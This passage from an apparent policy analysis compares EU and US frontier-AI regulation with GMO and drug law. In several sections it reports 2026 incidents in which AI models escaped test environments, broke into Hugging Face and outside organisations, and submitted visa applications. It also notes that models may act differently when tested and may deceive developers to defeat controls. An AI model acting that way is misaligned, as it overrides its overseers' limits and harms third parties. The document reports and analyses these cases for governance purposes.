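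The company with the hiring software therefore has another sixteen months to comply, while the model's developer got no extension. The delay arose because the Commission modelled the Act on product-safety law, which leaves the details to standards bodies. Until those bodies finish, a company cannot easily check whether its software complies.

The Omnibus did not add to or shorten the list of high-risk uses, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, but it took AI in machinery out of the Act's high-risk regime. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, a system that only improves convenience or performance is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody. The high-risk rules therefore still depend on how a system is used, but they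 cover somewhat less than before.

The new ban on sexual images also depends on what the finished system does. A company may not sell a system intended to make such images, or a general image generator that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make them if the company has not taken reasonable precautions.

Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that several parliamentary groups on the centre and right thought the Omnibus did too little to simplify the law, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". The Omnibus still took less than eight months from proposal to signature, compared with almost three years for the gene-editing law. The August deadline helped. So did the modest aim, since postponing a duty is easier than changing what triggers it and doesn't require lawmakers to agree on what AI is.

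### Models that escaped before release

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the first difficult cases had occurred. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

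In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In late August the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had begun sending formal requests for information. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary.

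OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The formal requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

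On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question when it first reported the investigation. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for those purposes. Huxiu's commentary adds that a "provider" is somebody who places a model on the market. Together, these provisions could exempt a company from every duty under the Act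 for a dangerous model as long as it keeps that model in the laboratory.

Other lawyers read the law more broadly. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the law may cover models that a company uses only internally. The question matters for the Hugging Face case because OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". It will matter more as companies use unreleased models to develop new ones.

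The preamble to the AI Act gives this reading some support. It says that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are not affected. A company that uses an unreleased model to run a commercial service might therefore have duties. It is much less clear whether a company would have them if its model broke into another company's servers during a test.

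The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But lawmakers had planned trials in mind, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic system, and a model's escape from a closed test is not a planned trial.

The Commission could also focus on how the company manages risk overall. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models that carry systemic-risk duties, and one of the risks they must assess is loss of control. However, an escape by an unreleased model does not by itself show that a company assessed its released models badly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

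The GMO rules of 1990 had no such gap. A company needed consent to plant an experimental plot of maize even if it never intended to sell the seed, and the directive's companion law covered engineered microbes inside laboratories. A similar AI law would require developers to get permission before giving an experimental agent access to the live internet.

A catastrophe framing alone does not easily explain this gap. Lawmakers who feared that a developer might lose control of a model had good reason to cover the period before release, when the developer first finds out what the model can do. Yet they made most duties depend on "placing on the market", a standard term in product law. The term works well for toys, because a toy seldom hurts anyone before the manufacturer sells it. The product-law template was not the only reason for this choice, since some legislators also wanted to protect scientific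 research.

### How much of the GMO directive came back?

The table compares the 1990 directive with the two main parts of the AI Act.

| | GMO directive of 1990 | AI Act: high-risk uses | AI Act: systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Technique used to alter the organism | Intended use | Training compute, or designation by the Commission |
| When duties begin | Before an outdoor experiment | Before sale or use | Mostly on release, with earlier notification |
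| Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Public authorities | Usually the company | The company, under the AI Office's supervision |
| How the EU can change the trigger | New legislation | The Commission can amend the list of uses within limits | The Commission can change the number |

As with GM crops, the EU wrote a special statute for a new technology and based it mainly on the treaty's single-market article, now Article 114, to stop member states from adopting conflicting rules. The AI Act otherwise mostly takes a different form. Under the 2021 proposal, regulation depended mainly on how a system was used. Companies usually assess their own systems, and a single government cannot force a vote on a new chatbot. Only the compute threshold resembles the trigger in the GM crop rules, and it is easier to contest and change.

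EU officials seem to reuse the forms of regulation they know rather than follow a fixed habit of regulating new technologies by method. The Commission's environment department had worked on dangerous chemicals and gave GMOs a similar system of prior notification. Its digital department drafted the AI Act and based it on the EU's system for manufactured goods. This explanation is an inference from the two texts, because nobody has yet reconstructed the drafting of the AI Act from internal minutes, as Kritikos did for the GMO directive.

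Framing still helps explain which dangers the law covers. Worries about unfair decisions match the list of high-risk uses, and worries about catastrophe match the compute threshold. Framing explains much less about when the duties begin or who checks that companies meet them.

It is too early to say whether the EU will be locked into these triggers. Lawmakers amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, but they mostly changed dates. A court could have more influence. If the Commission fines a company over an escape during testing, the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, and the judges would have to decide how far the research exemption extends. In 2018, a court ruling on the GMO rules' exemption for mutagenesis kept gene-edited crops under those rules.

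## US federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026: changing framings, few statutes

While the EU was negotiating and then amending the AI Act, two American presidents tried to steer much the same companies with executive orders and signed commitments. The commitments, which were voluntary, came first. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, agreed at the White House to have internal and external testers check new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also agreed to protect the models' weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy), share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images.

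The Biden administration presented these commitments as a matter of safety, security and trust. They had no basis in law. They applied to signatories' models that were more capable than the best ones already on the market. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered much the same issues.

### Compulsory reports under a law from 1950

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In it, the White House warned of AI that "deepens discrimination and bias" in hiring, housing and healthcare, and also addressed weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, but one section placed duties on private companies.

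A president generally needs a statute to make companies hand over information. Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The act lets the government demand information about the industries that national defence depends on, and a company that refuses can face a fine. Under the order, a developer had to report to the Commerce Department if it used, or planned to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

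Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations (6 × parameters × training tokens), just over the order's threshold of 10²⁶. The threshold was ten times the one the EU later adopted, and no known model had crossed it when Biden signed the order. A developer above the threshold had to report its training plans, how it protected the weights, and the results of its safety tests, but it did not need permission to train or release a model.

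In 1987 the USDA relied on a law about plant pests so that it could see engineered plants before anyone grew them, much as the Commerce Department later relied on a law about military supply to learn about powerful models before anyone released them. But the USDA's rule lasted more than thirty years, while Biden's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. The USDA had issued a formal regulation, which an agency can replace only by publishing a proposal, answering comments and defending the result in court. The Commerce Department proposed such a regulation in September 2024, with quarterly reports, but never finished it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

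### Dominance

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and White House advisers to write an action plan. It contained no trigger and imposed no duties on developers.

The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan described winning the AI race as both a security and an economic imperative. The plan listed tasks for federal agencies and had no legal force of its own. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* summarises the three executive orders that Trump issued with it. One dealt with data centres and another with exports. The third directed agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity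 and "ideological neutrality" first. It was the only one of the three to set conditions on the models themselves, and these applied only to developers who wanted to sell to the government.

Some of Biden's policy continued despite the new language. The plan also called for government testing of frontier models for national security risks. This job went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. According to the accounting firm EY, CAISI made voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 to examine their models before release. It had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under its old name. Early access for government testers may have survived the change of president and framing because developers were not required to provide it.

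### A new danger and a thirty-day window

The administration's attitude changed again in the spring of 2026. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the shift to Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and says OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern. Officials were now worried specifically that somebody might use such a model to break into hospitals, banks or government networks.

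Some of them talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House then invited AI executives to a late May signing ceremony for an AI executive order, but cancelled it after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the country's lead over China. Less than two weeks after the cancellation, he signed a similar order (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

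The final text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026. It opens by praising the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The cancelled draft had allowed 90 days.

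The trigger therefore depends on what the finished model can do, which makes it more product-based than Biden's compute threshold. The trigger is also secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas it can estimate training compute itself by multiplying parameters by tokens.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the logic of Biden's and Trump's orders as identical, since both let the government learn about powerful models before the public can use them. The orders share that aim but differ in form. Biden's required companies to send reports, while Trump's invites them to hand over the model itself, which gives officials much better information if the company agrees.

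The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The cancelled draft contained the same restriction, so it did not result from executives' lobbying against that draft. Their lobbying may, however, have led to the shorter window.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June order as voluntary in form but says it builds institutional machinery. A voluntary process can still shape what companies do, as GM food developers treat the FDA's voluntary consultations as a normal step. But the FDA can also take an unsafe food off the market. The order gives nobody a comparable power over an unsafe AI model, so a company risks less by not taking part.

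### The Accord

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. On 29 September, the leaders of these three companies, along with those of Google, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control.

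The first layer is a set of controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and should stop it from hacking into other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board hears from everyone and makes sure somebody fixes the problems. Listed companies supervise their accounts in roughly this way.

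The Accord covers training as well as deployment, so on paper it applies before release, a period the EU's AI Act may miss. Unlike the Act, it is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which is close to what the companies had said in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the earlier commitments, are not among the six.

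On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also asked Congress to put the new term into law and promised not to stifle a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The order changed how the government describes the technology, but the new name by itself gave no company a new duty. The Accord's list of dangers is better evidence of what officials feared, because its line about hacking plainly reflects the summer's incidents.

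Even people close to the Accord reacted to it differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Sacks thought it showed the companies "accepting responsibility".

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as its leaders. Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

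On 3 December the six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, accepted deadlines for carrying out the Accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

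A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract. The promises might still have some legal force under an old statute that lets the FTC sue companies for deceiving the public. A company that advertised an audit it never commissioned would risk such a lawsuit.

### What Congress passed, and what it didn't

Congress has passed laws on AI, but mostly on subjects other than the safety of frontier models. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies to publishing the image, whatever software produced it. The defence act for 2026 directed the Pentagon to set up a committee on the military implications of very advanced AI. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates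 federal research, also became law as part of a defence act (House Science Committee, 2026). None of these laws requires a frontier developer to test a model before releasing it.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, given the federal government power to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would introduce a bill before the November elections.

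Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a different bill on AI risk more quickly by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) dates this to the Tuesday of that week, the same day Trump and the six companies signed the Accord.

The Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. In a letter published on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI and suggested considering a ban on systems that improve themselves without human control (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies.

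### Why the form changed less than the framing

| Instrument | Main framing | Legal basis | Trigger | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments, July 2023 | Safety and trust | None | A signature, and a model beyond the existing frontier | Voluntary testing and sharing of information |
| Order 14110, October 2023 | Safety and civil rights | Defense Production Act | 10²⁶ operations | Compulsory reports |
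| Order 14179 and Action Plan, 2025 | Dominance | President's control of agencies | Sale to the government | Conditions on federal purchases |
| June order, 2026 | Dominance, with a cyber danger | President's control of agencies | Score on classified tests | Voluntary access before release |
| Accord, September 2026 | Pride in the technology, with a fear of losing control | None | A signature, and work on frontier models | Voluntary controls and audits |

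The framing of federal AI policy shifted from safety to dominance, then partly back to safety, in about three years. All five instruments came from the White House, and four of them left frontier developers free to refuse. This is some evidence that the choice between a statute and something weaker does not depend on the framing.

Order 14110 is the exception, and an important one. An administration that stressed safety wrote it, and it included a trigger and compulsory duties. The next administration saw AI as a race and abolished those duties almost immediately. If we look only at whether companies had to do anything, framing predicts the change fairly well. But a renewed sense of danger was not enough by itself to bring compulsion back, since Trump's officials became worried in 2026 and still did not restore it.

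A divided Congress explains the lack of a statute in 2023 and 2024, when Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate. It explains less well why there was none in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held both chambers and the presidency. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a party with a narrow majority needs votes from the other side. An executive order needs only the president's signature, and that difference would push any president towards orders, whatever he thought of AI.

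In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) instead blame Schumer's decision, as majority leader, to hold much of the Senate's 2023 work on AI behind closed doors, which they think wasted an opportunity. They may be right, but EU lawmakers also negotiated the final AI Act in private and still passed it.

Industry clearly had some influence. Three men persuaded the president to cancel a ceremony overnight, and the order he later signed asked for a third of the access sought in the draft. But the companies don't all want the same thing, as Amodei's reaction to the Accord shows. Trump had also objected to burdensome rules long before anyone lobbied him about that draft. The May episode is stronger evidence that industry can weaken an order than that it decides whether Congress passes a statute.

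A shared imaginary, or collective vision, of American leadership is another possible explanation. Biden's order also called for the United States to lead in AI, so this vision ran through both presidencies. But it accompanied compulsory reports, then no reports, then voluntary audits. It may help explain why neither president asked developers to get permission before releasing a model, but it cannot explain the differences between the orders or why some senators who share it were drafting a power to block models.

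Institutions therefore explain more of the continuity than a national vision does, but they don't explain which risks officials chose to worry about. The trigger changed from computing power to skill at cyberattacks after Mythos appeared, and the Accord added unintended hacking after models had escaped.

The Reagan administration also declined to seek a new statute in 1986, and Representative Fuqua's bill got no further than Warner's. But existing laws still made review of genetically modified crops compulsory. The EPA could block sales of an insecticidal maize by refusing to register it. No federal law lets an agency block a language model in this way, so without a new statute, oversight of frontier AI rests mainly on developers' promises.

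The new Congress will test the institutional explanation. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to have as many as 56 Senate seats, still short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes.

### Should a frontier model need approval, as a drug does?

Before testing a new drug on people, an American company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal data and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. The company then tests the drug in stages, from a few dozen people to several thousand. To sell it, the company must persuade the FDA that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. A similar AI law would forbid a developer from releasing a frontier model until a regulator agreed that it was safe enough.

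The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an FDA for algorithms in 2017. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would like an agency to license the most capable models.

Supporters argue first that the developer should have to show that releasing its model is safe, because it knows the most about the model and earns money from the release. At present the government would have to discover a danger itself, probably after it had caused harm. Supporters also argue that some harms could not be undone, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. And a common rule would help careful companies, which could spend an extra month on testing without losing customers to a rival that skipped it.

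The history of drug law supports the first point. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time. Congress did not require FDA approval until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere. People who want an approval requirement for AI want it in place before similar disasters happen.

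Critics reply that nobody knows what the regulator would test. The FDA judges a drug for a specific illness in specific patients, whereas a general-purpose model has no specific use. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about rules for such models in general. But a regulator could test for narrower abilities, such as whether the model can help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a protected network. The June order already relies on the government being able to measure the second.

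Rare failures are a harder problem. If testers give a model n random tasks and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less often than about 3 times in n. After a million tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be close to 3 in a million, or up to 3,000 failures a day for a model that handles a billion requests a day. Drug trials have the same weakness, which is why doctors discover some side effects only after a drug is on sale. The problem is worse with AI because malicious users will look for the failures, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

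Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the incidents of 2026, which happened during testing. Here the comparison with drugs favours supporters of an "FDA for AI", since the FDA controls trials as well as sales. But copying the FDA model faithfully would involve officials in the companies' daily research, which is far more than most of these proposals seem to include.

Another objection to requiring approval is that it would cause delay. The best-known version is Trump's worry about China, although Chinese companies already need official clearance before offering many AI services to the public. The better economic objection is that approval would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork, so it is reasonable to be suspicious when the head of one asks for licences. A high threshold would spare small developers, but it would not address foreign models that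 Americans can download.

A licensing agency would also give the government much power over what people can read and say. Lennett reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, argues that even the voluntary June order could let officials extend their control to content. Trump's order that the government buy only ideologically neutral models makes this fear more plausible. A president who had to approve every frontier model could make political demands of its developer, and an independent agency would reduce that risk only as far as it stayed independent.

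The September draft in the Senate would have been a compromise. It would have let the government block a model without requiring approval first, so a developer could release a model unless officials acted, much as drug companies could release drugs between 1938 and 1962. This costs less than requiring approval and gives officials fewer chances to make improper demands. But it works only if officials learn about a dangerous model in time, so it would need the mandatory reports that Trump abolished in 2025, or something very similar.

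## State AI laws, federal pre-emption and the precedent of GM food labels

State legislatures have already brought back some of the compulsory reporting that Trump abolished. Congress could override these state laws through pre-emption, by which a valid federal statute displaces any state law that conflicts with it. Congress pre-empted a state law on GM food in July 2016, four weeks after that law took effect.

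### Vermont's label and the federal one

Vermont's Act 120, passed in 2014 and effective from 1 July 2016, required manufacturers to label food sold in the state's shops if they had produced it wholly or partly with genetic engineering. JD Supra's *Vermont Act 120 and Beyond* calls it the first law of its kind and notes that a lawsuit against it was still pending as the effective date approached. The law based labelling on how food was made, whereas federal agencies said they considered only the product itself. The FDA still held that a GM food needed no special label if it did not differ materially from its conventional counterpart.

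Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, but a national food company cannot easily print separate packets for it. General Mills, Campbell and several other companies said they would label their products nationwide. The industry wanted a single federal standard. Congress passed one with votes from both parties, and President Obama signed it on 29 July 2016.

The federal law cancelled state labelling rules at once but gave USDA two years to write the replacement. USDA published its rule in December 2018 and made it compulsory from January 2022, so American shoppers went more than five years without compulsory labels.

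Under the federal law, a food is "bioengineered" if it contains genetic material modified with recombinant DNA techniques in a way that neither conventional breeding nor nature could have produced. The definition therefore depends on both the method used and the resulting product. Wheat shortened by a small CRISPR deletion would not need a label. Manufacturers could disclose a bioengineered food with words, a symbol, a QR code or a number that shoppers could text. Congress gave USDA no power to fine those who ignored the rule.

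USDA then interpreted the word "contains" narrowly, so a food did not count as bioengineered if refining left no modified genetic material that a laboratory could detect. This exempted much of the oil from GM soya and the sugar from GM beet, which need labels in the EU. A coalition of retailers and consumer groups sued in 2020 and lost on most points in the district court, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA’s Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule*.

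The plaintiffs did better on appeal. On 31 October 2025, in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously held that USDA had made a legal error by excluding refined foods from the definition of bioengineered food (Mondaq's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*). Genetic material may be present even when a test cannot detect it. Eichenberger, of the National Agricultural Law Center, explains that the ruling will extend disclosure to a category of food that was previously exempt. The judges also told the lower court to strike down the QR-code and text-message disclosure options going forward.

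USDA could still restore the exemption in another way. Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025) notes that the judges distinguished the definition from USDA's power to set an amount below which a food needs no label, and that USDA might base this amount on what tests can detect. According to Haynes Boone's *USDA’s Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025), the old rule stays in force until the district court issues its orders and USDA writes a new rule. The courts were still deciding which foods the federal law covered nine years after Congress replaced Vermont's law with it.

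### California's veto and its second attempt

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first state bill on catastrophic AI risk to reach a governor. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as Biden's executive order. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

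Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting largely to how it determined which models to cover. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the largest ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting or to make important decisions. These objections are close to a demand for a product-based rule. But several large AI companies and some of California's members of Congress had lobbied against the bill, so the veto message may not contain all his reasons.

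Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a second test, the size of the company. Neither test depends on how the model is used. Newsom therefore signed a law with much the same trigger he had criticised a year earlier, though with lighter duties attached. The legislature also conceded his point about small models. It found that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may then need another law, according to the text published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September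 2025* (2025).

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

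A false arrest or a biased hiring decision falls far outside this definition, however many people suffer one.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and later amended it to resemble California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such law and the first to require outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical.

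| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue for the heavier duties | No test | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
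| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | Every year | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

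A large AI developer in California must publish a safety framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses and how it protects the model's weights. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also protect employees who report dangers. The state can fine it for breaking its own framework, but the law does not set how much risk a developer may accept.

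Under the version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, auditors check whether a company has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. The auditors may have no financial interest in the company, and their pay may not depend on the result. They see unredacted documents, and the company must publish their report within 30 days, with its secrets removed. But a company with a lax framework could pass the audit by following that framework.

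### The same model in two companies

Suppose two Californian companies train identical models with 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations each, just over the threshold. A third company trains a slightly smaller model and stays just under it.

| Operations | Company's annual revenue | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 × 10²⁶ | $600 million | Safety framework, published risk assessments, reports on internal use, incident reports; fines of up to $1 million |
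| 1.02 × 10²⁶ | $400 million | A short description of each released model, and incident reports; no fines |
| 9.6 × 10²⁵ | $600 million | None |

The first two models in the table are identical and equally dangerous, but only one of their makers has to publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe. The method still matters, because the number of operations determines which companies the law covers. Among those companies, size determines most of what each must do. The legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", although the second company is small and not behind the frontier.

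Neither the United States nor the European Union regulated crops by the size of the developer. If USDA had done so, Monsanto's maize would have needed a review, while the virus-resistant papaya, which university researchers developed, might have needed none. Small developers would have welcomed this, since they complain most about the cost of approval. But a gene that spreads from a university's field does as much harm as one that spreads from Monsanto's, and many laboratories can engineer a plant. Supervising developers is practical for AI because very few companies can yet afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

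A state that regulates AI developers can also regulate how they train and use models internally. The EU's AI Act attaches most of its duties to placing a model on the market, but in California a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must send the state a summary every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule.

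The reporting rules are much narrower. A "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to defeat its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The escape from OpenAI's test environment into Hugging Face would probably not qualify unless it involved such deception. SB 53 lists evading control as one of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, but it does not require a company to report every escape.

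### Should rules follow the developer?

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues generally for regulating the inputs to AI, meaning the companies, data and computing power behind it. He thinks regulators who write product rules count the harms in one field at a time and ignore the benefits in others. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor may also help a criminal, and a regulator cannot prevent the criminal use without making the model a worse tutor. He also expects autonomous agents to weaken the link between a developer's choices and a particular harm. If a developer cannot predict what its agent will do, strict liability for every result may stop the developer from releasing the agent rather than make the agent safer.

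His most convincing argument is that a rule for finished products does little about a model that escapes while its developer is using it internally. The incidents of 2026 were roughly of this kind. He adds that a company in a desperate race may release an unsafe product and accept the penalty.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. He suggests that smartphones and social media may have harmed teenagers through their combined spread, which no review of a single phone or app would have caught. That may be true, but a review of each company's plans for preventing mass casualties would have missed it too. After a switch to inputs, someone would still have to decide whether a powerful model's benefits justify its risks, and SB 53 leaves that decision to the company.

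Leicht accepts the main drawback of his approach: more scams, lost jobs and crimes made easier by AI, which narrower rules might have prevented. People who care most about present harms will find this unacceptable. They can answer that a state can regulate both the developer of a model and the employer who uses it to reject job applicants.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could train the most capable model in the world and still fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold. A bill now before Congress would partly fix this by counting what a company spends on AI, although it keeps a revenue test, with a lower threshold of $50 million.

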